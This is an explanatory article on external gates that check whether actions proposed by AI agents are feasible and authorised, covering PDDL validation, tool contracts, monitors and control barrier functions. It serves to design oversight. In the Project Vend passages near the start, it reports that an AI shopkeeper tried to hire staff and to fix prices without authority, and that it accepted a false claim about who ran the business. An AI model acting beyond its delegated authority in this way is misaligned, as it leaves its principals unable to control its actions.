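# Feasibility and authority checks on actions proposed by AI systems

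## What the two checks ask

A computer system runs feasibility and authority checks on an action after an AI system proposes it and before it takes effect. The feasibility check tests whether the action can succeed given the physical, time and resource limits at that moment. The authority check determines whether the AI system is authorized to take the action. Both checks have become more necessary as AI models have moved from writing text to taking actions. An *agent* is a model with tools attached, such as an email account, a booking database or a robot arm. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that many agents run a command as soon as the model produces it.

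A *proposal* is an action that an AI system has suggested but that has not yet happened. Treating a model's output as a proposal is a design decision. In *Mimir* (2026), a system for controlling irrigation, a language model suggests an action, programs calculate its consequences, and the model revises its suggestion based on the results. The model's output can change where the search for a good plan begins, but it can't change the physical evidence or who may execute the plan.

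The *gate* is the component outside the model that every proposal must pass before it can take effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, study about the simplest kind there is, a function with two possible outputs:

g(tool, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

The function looks up the records relevant to a command, such as the flight reservation an agent is trying to cancel, and checks the command against a rule. It doesn't write any data or call a model. If it rejects the command, the agent receives the reason and can plan again.

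*Feasibility* means that an action can be completed within the physical, time and resource limits that apply when it starts and while it runs. *Authority* is the right to take an action, held directly or delegated by someone entitled to do so. *Capability* is what a system can technically do with its tools and credentials, whether or not it is allowed to. The *principal* is the person or organisation the system acts for, such as the owner of the mailbox or the airline whose bookings it handles.

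### Four things that are easy to confuse

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates system capability, current feasibility, the actor's authority and the authorisation of a particular action. A trading agent, for example, has the capability to send orders to a broker through its software and credentials. Feasibility depends on whether the account has enough buying power at that moment. The agent's authority is its principal's permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each. An $8,000 order is within that limit, but the firm may also require authorisation for each order in the form of a compliance clearance. Without the clearance the order has to wait, and if the compliance desk withdraws a clearance already given, the gate refuses the order even though the $10,000 limit is unchanged.

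Shajari's condition for letting an action through to execution comes down to one line, in which q is the proposed action with its exact values and t is the time:

q may proceed at t only if Authorised(q, t) and Feasible(q, t)

Passing one check does not make up for failing the other. Both checks apply at a specific time, because balances run down and authority can change between approval and execution. Capability counts only towards feasibility, since an agent with no connection to a broker cannot place an order, and contributes nothing to authorisation. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls confusing capability with permission a category error. A robot that can administer medication does not automatically have permission to do so in a clinic, and one allowed to run a warehouse unsupervised may not have the same freedom in a care home.

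*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses "capabilities" for whatever determines that an action is feasible in a given context, which merges Shajari's terms "capability" and "feasibility". For example, a storm can make a flight infeasible without changing the aircraft's capability. Keeping the terms separate is more useful to someone building a gate, because capability changes rarely and the gate can look it up, while feasibility has to be worked out each time.

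Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) includes an everyday example of each combination. The AI company and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Anthropic reports that in the first months, Claudius raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95 because demand was high. This was feasible because Claudius had access to the checkout system, and authorised because pricing was its job.

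Later, a member of staff reported shoplifting, and the model tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. The offer was feasible, but nobody had given the model the power to employ people, and the wage was below California's minimum. A contract to fix the price of onions for January also failed on authority. The model and a second AI acting as its chief executive were ready to go ahead until an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Permission from a principal could not have fixed this, since Anthropic had no such power to delegate.

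The model also responded to the shoplifting by proposing to message the thieves and demand payment. This was arguably authorised, since collecting money from customers is part of running a shop and the model had a tool for creating payment links. But it was infeasible because nobody knew who the thieves were.

In the remaining combination, the model has neither the authority nor the means to act. An example is a purchase that the model pays for by itself, since Anthropic withheld any payment interface so that the model would always go through a human before buying. Where it is possible, withholding a tool takes the least effort of any control, because it makes the unauthorised action infeasible and no later check has to catch it.

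Often that option is missing, because the same tool can perform both permitted and forbidden actions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the instruction. The instruction does not clearly permit deleting the thumbnail permanently, though the computer can do either. People do not always agree on which actions are permitted. Three annotators judged 156 such scenarios and were unanimous on only 79.

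### Why confidence answers neither question

The probability a model attaches to its own proposal has a poor record as a guide to feasibility, so a high number should not replace the checks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 100 programming tasks and then had each model estimate the chance that its finished work was correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its estimates averaged 77%.

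The estimates barely separated successes from failures, so lowering every estimate to correct for overconfidence would not be enough. Kaddour and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished work, with wide margins of error. No threshold on such estimates will block most failures without also blocking most successes. Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models that had just failed half of their tasks still predicted that they would succeed more often than not.

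Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested something closer to what the gate checks. They took tasks that several models had solved, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. Nine models were then told to judge feasibility first and to stop if a required tool was missing. On average across four sets of tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst with 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

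These three studies appeared between December 2025 and May 2026, and newer models may judge themselves better than the tested models did. Even then, a model's confidence would not be enough to justify an action, because the confidence and the proposal come from the same picture of the world. If a robot's map is out of date and a pallet now blocks the aisle, both the planned route and the high confidence in it are wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) states formally that a high probability under the model does not imply that the action deserves authorisation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, similarly notes that well-calibrated models can still depend on failing sensors or an incomplete list of constraints.

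An estimate of 99% that a permanent deletion will work is irrelevant to authority, because it doesn't indicate whether the user allowed the deletion. Shajari's rule that confidence signals can count as evidence, but should not be treated as authorisation decisions, seems right here.

### Why the gate stands outside the model

Relying instead on a model to check itself against limits written into its instructions is risky, because how a model judges an action is a weak guide to what it does when acting. In Pochampally's study, ten models judged proposed actions and later carried out the same tasks with tools. All ten chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

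Self-checking also depends on some sign that an action went wrong. Reddy and colleagues tested an agent on airline customer service, where the booking tools carried out any well-formed command, including ones that the airline's policy forbade. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. Asking the agent to reflect on such a run gives it no new facts. A gate can catch the forbidden change because it compares the command with the reservation before the command runs.

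An AI supervisor may share the faults of the AI it supervises. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive was supposed to impose discipline on the AI shopkeeper, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two had many of the same blind spots because they used the same underlying model. The shopkeeper was also open to persuasion about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the human overseers had to take back control.

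*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) assigns intent to the model and enforcement to a fixed rule outside it, as most designs now do. Persuasive text cannot change the rule's decision because the rule does not take persuasion as an input. The paper proves that no output of the model can cause a denied action to run, provided that the rule is correctly implemented and every action goes through it. The proof does not cover a badly chosen rule or false information about the state of the world, and preventing these problems is much of the work in building a gate.

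Security engineers had this idea in the early 1970s and called it a *reference monitor*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *general reference monitor concept* that covers any mechanism that enforces a constraint. The corresponding security control, which SPARTA's *AC-25* applies to spacecraft, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The "always invoked" requirement is easy to get wrong with agents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) observes that an "allow" from the gate does not by itself show that execution depended on it. If the agent holds a second password to the same system, it can act even when the gate refuses.

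Even a simple gate outside the model can block many commands. In *SAGE* (2026), four language models planned 38 robot tasks, and the gate blocked 206 commands whose preconditions did not hold. A precondition fails, for example, when a robot is told to put an object into a closed container. Some questions are hard to settle with fixed rules, such as whether a customer has really agreed to a change. The gate in *Think Before You Act* uses ordinary code to check facts in the records and a separate decision model, with a probability threshold, for questions that depend on the conversation. This gate is still outside the model that proposed the action, but it is less protected against persuasive text than a gate that uses only fixed rules.

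### The order of the steps

Someone building or auditing a gate can take the work in this order:

1. Write the action down with its exact values. *Faramesh* (2026) argues that without one standard form, two wordings of the same action can receive different answers.
2. Check physics, time and resources.
3. Check authority: what the system may do, and whether the person who granted that power was entitled to grant it.
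4. Recheck at execution, since the facts may have changed.
5. Decide whether to allow the action, change it, refuse it or pass it to a person.
6. Measure how often the gate lets bad actions through and how often it stops good ones.

An action has to pass both checks, so swapping steps 2 and 3 would not change the result. Feasibility comes first here mainly so that people, such as managers, don't spend time reviewing actions that cannot be done. The reverse order is more efficient when the authority check is a quick look-up and the feasibility check needs a long simulation.

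### The drone example

In an invented example, a blood bank's AI dispatcher proposes at 14:00 to send drone D3 with 1.8 kg of blood to a clinic 24 km away by 14:30. The blood bank is the principal, and the gate sits between the dispatcher and the drone.

| Matter | Facts at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Drone | Flies at 25 m/s, carries at most 2.0 kg, tolerates 12 m/s of wind |
| Forecast wind | Headwind of 5 to 8 m/s outbound, which becomes a tailwind on the return |
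| Preparation | Loading takes 4 to 9 minutes (usually 6), pre-flight checks take 3 |
| Take-off slot | 14:05 to 14:10 |
| Battery | Holds 1,000 Wh, is 90% charged, must keep 200 Wh in reserve |
| Flights each may order | Duty manager up to 25 km, dispatcher up to 20 km |

Capability here means that the dispatcher has the technical means to send D3 a take-off command. The load, wind, take-off slot and battery affect whether the flight is feasible, and they apply only to this afternoon. The two distance limits are standing authority and are the same for every flight. This flight is authorised only if someone whose limit covers the distance has given an order for this drone, load and destination.

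## Writing actions and plans so that a machine can check them

A gate cannot compare a sentence such as "get the blood over to the clinic by half past two" with a load limit or a list of permissions. The AI system first has to express its proposal as a *typed action*, a record with named fields in which each field has a type, a unit and a range of allowed values. The drone dispatcher's proposal fits into five fields:

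| Field | Type and unit | Allowed values | Proposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | word from a fixed list | deliver, return, hold | deliver |
| drone | identifier | drones in the fleet register | D3 |
| load | number, in kilograms | above 0, at most 2.0 | 1.8 |
| destination | identifier | registered landing sites | clinic |
| deliver_by | date and time, with time zone | later than now | today, 14:30 |

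A *format check* tests whether each proposed value has the allowed type and falls within the allowed range. It catches a missing deadline, a load of "about two kilos", and a load of 1,800 from a dispatcher that worked in grams. The record has no field for the distance (24 km), because the gate can look it up and would have to check any figure the model supplied.

The format check accepts a wrong value if it falls within the allowed range. It accepts 1.3 kg for a parcel that weighs 1.8 kg, and D3 on a day when D3 is in the workshop. If the blood bank serves two clinics, the check accepts either one, even if the dispatcher picked the wrong one.

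Models propose well-formed but impossible steps much more often than malformed ones. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, planning tasks in plain language and checked every step of their answers against formal rules that the models could not see. When the models wrote a whole plan in advance, only 1.3% of the answers were malformed, but between 46% and 64% of the plans, depending on the prompting method, contained a step that was impossible at that point in the plan.

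### Preconditions and effects

To catch an impossible step, the gate needs two lists for each kind of action. *Preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the action starts, and *effects* are the facts that the action makes true or false. The standard notation for both is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers introduced in 1998. A PDDL *domain file* defines the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. A *task file* lists the actual objects, the facts at the start and the goal. Here is the drone's flight as a PDDL action:

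```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?d - drone ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?d ?from) (checked ?d))
  :effect (and (at ?d ?to)
               (not (at ?d ?from))
               (not (checked ?d))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, so the same definition covers every drone and every route. The drone must be at the starting point and have passed its pre-flight check. Afterwards it is at the destination and no longer at the starting point, and it needs a new check before it flies again.

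A *validator* is a program that runs through a plan on paper, using these definitions, before anything moves. The usual one for PDDL is VAL, which dates from 2004. It works as follows:

1. Start with the facts in the task file.
2. Test the preconditions of the next action against the current facts. If one is false, stop and report it.
3. Delete the facts that the action makes false and add the facts that it makes true.
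4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions are left.
5. Test whether the goal holds.

Written as sets, with s₀ for the starting facts and aₜ for the action at step t, the facts after each step are

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − deleted(aₜ)) ∪ added(aₜ)

and a plan of n steps is valid if sₜ₋₁ contains the preconditions of aₜ at every step and sₙ contains the goal.

Suppose the dispatcher plans to load the blood, fly to the clinic and unload. Loading requires the drone and the parcel to be in the same place, and D3 and the blood both start at the blood bank. Loading also cancels any earlier pre-flight check, because it changes the drone's weight.

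| Step | Preconditions | Result of the test | Change to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. load blood, D3, bank | D3 at bank, blood at bank | Both true | Blood aboard D3 and no longer at bank |
| 2. fly D3, bank, clinic | D3 at bank, D3 checked | "D3 checked" is false | None, VAL stops here |
| 3. unload blood, D3, clinic | D3 at clinic, blood aboard D3 | Not tested | None |

VAL reports the failing step and the unmet precondition, so the dispatcher can insert a pre-flight check between loading and take-off. All four steps of the corrected plan pass, and the blood ends up at the clinic. If the dispatcher had also dropped the unloading step, every remaining action would have been possible, but VAL would have reported that the plan missed its goal.

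When VAL rejects a plan, another might still work. Finding out whether any plan exists takes a search, which is a planner's job. In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team tested recognised the impossibility only 32 times. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in small open models. The larger ones were better at judging whether an action was currently possible, but hardly better at judging whether a situation could ever come about. An agent can therefore keep submitting new plans for a task that has no solution, so a gate should limit the number of attempts and then pass the task to a person.

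The basic version of PDDL can only represent facts that are true or false. Version 2.1 adds quantities and actions with durations, which *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) uses to plan emergency work. The *fly* action above doesn't include the battery, the wind or the 14:30 deadline, so a plan that passes VAL could still fail because of any of them.

### Can language models write valid plans?

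Until recently most planning researchers thought that language models could not plan. Studies from 2022 onwards found that the models produced plausible plans that failed validation, especially when researchers replaced familiar names of objects and actions with random strings. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, while feedback from an external validator made them better. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models could not plan, but could suggest plans for reliable external programs to test.

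Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, overturned the first half of that conclusion. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the answers. Some tasks had up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings.

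Results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the plans are repetitive. In Rovers, which involves managing the resources of planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45, while LAMA, an older classical planner, solved 34. The total is therefore not a reliable guide to performance on problems like Rovers.

Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and counted only the valid ones, so 245 is the score of the model and validator together. This matters for a gate because a language model that cannot solve a task may return an invalid plan that looks fine, whereas a classical planner returns no plan. The tests left out temporal and numeric planning, so they don't show whether a model can plan around a deadline or a limited battery.

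Other studies of models from about the same generation found similar results. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks, 48 in each of two classic domains. The tasks were deliberately hard for classical planners, and the two planners tested solved between 7 and 31 tasks per domain within five minutes. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found near-optimal plans for block-stacking problems too large for classical search to solve. The newest models probably do even better.

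Small models that fit on a robot may not plan reliably outside the domains they were trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains, but for none of the tasks in two domains it had not seen.

### Where tool-using plans first break

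Software tools have preconditions too, even if nobody has written them in PDDL. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, its preconditions hold at that moment, and any value it takes from an earlier call exists. The researchers replayed 6,768 agent runs call by call and recorded the first call in each that failed this test. The runs covered 564 tasks, three models and four ways of organising the agent. The scoring program was deterministic and used no language model.

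The usual measure, whether the agent got the right result in the end, misses invalid calls made along the way. On 200 tasks that required several function calls, GPT-5.4 following an unchecked plan reached the right result in 94% of runs, but every call was executable in only 47% of runs. In most of the other runs, the agent made an invalid call and then recovered. For example, an agent might try to delete a contact without the contact's identifier, get an error, look up the identifier and try again.

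Final success splits into two parts. If q is the share of runs with no invalid call, s the success rate in those runs, and r the success rate in the rest, then

final success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

With Llama-4 Maverick, a weaker model, 10 of 200 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 74%, but 93% of the successful runs included at least one invalid call. Such a call is harmless on a benchmark that only returns an error. It can be harmful in a workflow that moves money or changes records, because the steps before the error have already taken effect.

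Rezaeian and colleagues then had a second model check the plan before the agent started. With GPT-5.4, final success on the same 200 tasks stayed at 94%, and the share of runs with no invalid call rose from 47% to 94%. The benefit did not carry over to 164 airline and retail tasks in which the agent had to talk to a simulated customer. In a follow-up on those tasks with GPT-5.4 as the checker, the share changed by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and the check added about three minutes. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the customer's answers soon make the checked plan out of date. A gate that has approved a plan should therefore still test each call just before it runs.

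### Checking each step as it runs

Agents rarely check the current state on their own before they act. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team let models act one step at a time, the models checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure.

*SAGE*, the gate for household robots mentioned earlier, checks plans with about 250 lines of ordinary code. It tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand. The code runs the same loop as VAL and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick". Checking a whole plan takes 0.008 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave such a check out.

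The language model then rewrites only the part of the plan that failed. After an injected failure, recovery took 1.18 model calls on average, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned all the remaining steps.

How much the gate helps depends on the planner. The gate raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by about 11 percentage points for a model that wrote its plan in one go. The gains were smaller for planners that already worked in a more structured way, and could have been due to chance. On a separate benchmark, the rules made plans from two small models more executable but did not change how often the plans achieved their goals. All these results come from simulation.

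*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the whole plan with a check of each call. Every tool has a *contract*, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Policy rules cover the sequence of calls, such as which check must come before a cancellation. The agent writes its plan as a flowchart with branches. Before the first call, a program verifier called Dafny checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

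One example plan looks up a flight reservation, checks whether the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it if so. The Dafny verifier rejects this plan because the airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The agent receives the reason for the rejection and can retry up to eight times. While the plan runs, a monitor checks every call again. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the flowchart for another way to proceed.

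Across 207 tasks and four models, no run broke a written rule, while the best other method avoided violations on 93% of tasks. The monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the score counts broken rules, so the lack of violations is not very surprising. The effect on completed work is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Some of the alternatives also blocked calls while the agent worked, but they had no verified plan to fall back on.

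Most of the protection came from the monitor. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plan in advance reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor (along with some ready-made sub-plans) brought them to zero. The combination is expensive where the agent has to replan after each customer message. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without any guardrail.

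### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A validator tests only the constraints that someone has written down, which is the main weakness of all these methods. The corrected drone plan would pass VAL even in a gale, because the *fly* action has no precondition about wind. AI-generated plans for the US Air Force have also overlooked the weather. Adding a precondition such as "wind within limits" fixes the definition, but the gate then needs a forecast and a rule for deciding when the precondition holds.

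A missing effect can be as harmful as a missing precondition. If the definition of the *load* action omitted that loading cancels the pre-flight check, VAL would accept a plan that checks the empty drone and then loads it.

Constraints that are too strict are easier to find than constraints that are missing, because people complain when the gate stops a good action they are waiting for (a *false block*). When a missing constraint lets a bad action through (a *false accept*), nobody hears of it until something goes wrong. The source of the constraints affects which errors to expect and how an auditor can find them.

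Constraints written by hand are usually few enough to read in full, as with the 250 lines of SAGE. They cover what their author thought of, so they tend to miss unusual conditions. People find these gaps through accidents and near misses, or when someone who does the work reads the rules.

An auditor can compare the rules with manuals and policy documents. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people then checked clause by clause that every enforceable policy clause about changing data had a rule. For each of the three benchmarks, this took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 rules. Even so, He and colleagues found missing and wrongly encoded rules when they audited the results, and had to correct them. Comparing rules with a manual also can't reveal what the manual leaves out, such as things its writers assumed every trained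 operator would know.

Constraints generated by a model need the most checking, because they can be wrong and still look right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning, although most had correct syntax. This is a single benchmark, and newer models may translate better.

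*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning via Semantic-Enriched Agentic* (2026) lists typical faults in such translations, including missing parameters, unsupported keywords and missing effects. A syntax check catches some of these. The system also runs classical planners on a sample problem using the generated definitions. If an essential effect is missing, the planners find no solution, which exposes the fault. A missing precondition makes the problem easier, so the planners still find a solution and the test misses the fault.

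To find a missing precondition, a tester needs to give the validator plans that are known to be impossible, such as flying a drone in a 15 m/s wind when it tolerates only 12 m/s, and confirm that it rejects them. A nearly correct definition is not good enough. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), which has language models repair faulty definitions, counts a repair as a solution only if it passes every test, no matter how many of the individual corrections are right.

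Rules can also be learned from records of which actions worked. SAGE's developers used such records to automatically recover 14 of the 16 rules they had written for a simulator, and 13 of the 16 in houses that were new to the system. But developers can't learn a wind limit from a log in which every drone flew in light wind.

A gate can guard against one kind of omission by blocking any type of action that has no written preconditions. Forgetting an action entirely then causes a false block, which people notice. This does not help with *fly*, which has preconditions but lacks the one about wind.

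## Checking physical limits

To test a precondition such as "wind within limits", the gate has to know how strong the wind will be along the route, how far off the forecast could be, and how much wind the drone tolerates. Load, braking distance and the power on a transmission line raise similar questions, and a gate can handle them all in four steps:

1. Take a *state estimate*, the gate's current picture of the world, which may be wrong or out of date.
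2. Predict the state that would follow from the action.
3. Compare the prediction with each limit.
4. Allow the action only if the prediction stays clear of every limit by a *margin*, which allows for errors in the first two steps.

The prediction may take one line of arithmetic, or it may need a *digital twin*, a computer model of a real system that predicts what an action would do to it. Either way, the numbers should come from ordinary code rather than from the language model. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's wrong figures look as convincing as its right ones. Its rule for power grids is to report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it then passed a check. In the paper's test on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy demand unmet as a system that called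 a solver.

### A robot in a warehouse aisle

A small example from Or needs only one formula. A warehouse robot is heading for a pallet at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 seconds to react to an obstacle, its brakes slow it by 1.6 m/s every second, and the margin is 0.2 m.

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin

= 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2

= 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

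Something is blocking part of the robot's view, so it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor, which is the measured clearance minus the possible measurement error. The robot needs 0.95 m, so the gate must reject the command, however confident the planner is.

Without the margin, the robot would need 0.75 m and the command would pass with 5 cm to spare. An extra delay of 0.05 seconds would add 6 cm to the stopping distance, and the robot would hit the obstacle. At 1.0 m/s it needs only 0.76 m including the margin, so slowing down makes the move feasible.

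### Checking every state the evidence allows

A gate that tests only its best estimate can pass an action that fails if the estimate is slightly off. The stricter form of the check covers every state that the evidence allows. Let U be the set of those states, and write each limit k as a function cₖ(a, s) that is zero or negative when action a respects the limit in state s. Then

a passes only if cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0 for every limit k and every state s in U

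A command is within the robot's limit if c = stopping distance − clearance is at most zero. Suppose the sensors measure the clearance for one command as between 0.8 and 1.1 m. The command just passes at the midpoint, 0.95 m, where c is 0, but it fails the worst-case check because c is +0.15 m at 0.8 m.

If a limit gets steadily harder to meet as each quantity moves in one direction, the gate can test only the worst combination of values (the shortest clearance, the longest delay and the weakest brakes) instead of every combination.

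U should grow as the evidence ages. If the last reading of a forklift's position is half a second old and the forklift can move at 1 m/s, it may now be half a metre closer. The gate then becomes stricter without a separate rule about old data. But a gate that assumes the worst about everything causes false blocks, and in a busy warehouse the robot might never move. The person who sets the range for each quantity decides how to balance the risk of allowing an unsafe action against the risk of blocking a safe one.

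### Silent failures

The worst-case check offers no protection if the true state lies outside U. The result is what Or calls a *silent failure*, in which the gate authorises an action although the true state does not permit it, or although the evidence is too weak to justify it. The second condition covers actions that turn out to be safe by luck, such as a robot with a failed sensor driving down an aisle that happens to be empty.

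An out-of-date map that omits a pallet in the aisle can cause such a failure. A filter for harmful instructions passes "move to the target pallet" because the instruction isn't malicious, and the motor controller accepts the speed because the map shows free floor. No component crashes or reports an error before the robot reaches the pallet in the aisle.

To prevent this, the gate needs to check the state estimate before it checks the action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a *failure monitor* that looks for broken sensors and stale readings and stops a safety system from acting on them. A gate can likewise check how old each of its readings is, whether the sensor is working, and whether two independent sensors agree. If the inputs fail these checks, the robot should slow down, stop or look again, even when the formula indicates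 that the action is safe.

### Replacing an unsafe command with a safe one

Refusing a command can be a poor response when a machine is already moving. A *safety filter* instead replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. With 0.8 m of clearance, the warehouse robot can safely move at up to about 1.04 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.9 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1.2 m/s to 1.04 m/s.

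Engineers used related systems with human pilots before using them with AI models. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. This system switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre instead of looking for the nearest safe command. Like a safety filter, it doesn't depend on how the pilot or model arrived at a command, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time the model changes.

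A filter has to keep the machine in safe states, meaning states from which it can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is unsafe because no command can prevent the crash. A ground vehicle can recover by stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

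### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* tells the filter how close the machine is to the edge of its safe states. The function, h, is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, a founding paper on the method, limit how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

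Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. h is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge. Some earlier versions did not let h fall anywhere, which would have stopped a robot from approaching even a distant wall.

For the warehouse robot, h can be the spare distance, meaning the clearance minus the stopping distance. Let d be the clearance, v the speed and u the acceleration, which is negative when the robot brakes. With the delay and braking figures from above,

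h = d − (0.25v + v² / 3.2 + 0.2)

rate of change of h = −v − u × (0.25 + v / 1.6)

At 1.2 m/s the bracket in the second line equals 1, so the rate is −1.2 − u. If the designer chooses α(h) = 2h, the rule becomes u ≤ 2h − 1.2. Suppose the planner wants to keep driving at 1.2 m/s:

| Clearance | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 m | 0.60 m | 0 | Lets the robot hold its speed |
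| 1.25 m | 0.30 m | −0.6 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.95 m | 0 | −1.2 m/s² | Brakes harder |

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies the rule with the smallest squared difference from the proposed command. The robot slows gradually as it nears the obstacle rather than making an emergency stop at the last moment.

The guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set depends on several conditions:

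- The robot has to start in the safe set. With only 0.8 m of clearance at 1.2 m/s, h is −0.15 m and the robot is already outside.
- From every safe state, the machine must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. The robot meets this condition, because full braking makes h rise by 0.4 m/s at any speed.
- The command has to affect the rate of change of h directly. The clearance alone would not work as h, because braking changes the speed immediately but the clearance only afterwards.
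- The equations of motion have to be right. A robust version of the rule allows for bounded disturbances, such as a slope or a gust, by requiring the inequality to hold for all of them. If the possible disturbances form a box or another shape with flat sides, it is enough to check the corners.

The second condition often fails when there are several limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies filters whose limits contradict one another or require more than the motors can deliver. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a tall load that tips over if the robot brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². At a clearance of 1.25 m, the obstacle limit requires braking of at least 0.6 m/s², so no command meets both limits. When all the limits apply to one quantity, as here, a command can meet them all as long as the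 largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound. For systems with linear equations, the paper derives a test that designers can run in advance to check whether such conflicts can arise.

The designer has to decide what the filter does when it finds no safe command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a robot-arm filter that instead runs the original command and logs the event. This filter therefore stops protecting the arm when the limits are hardest to meet, and an auditor should check any filter for this behaviour.

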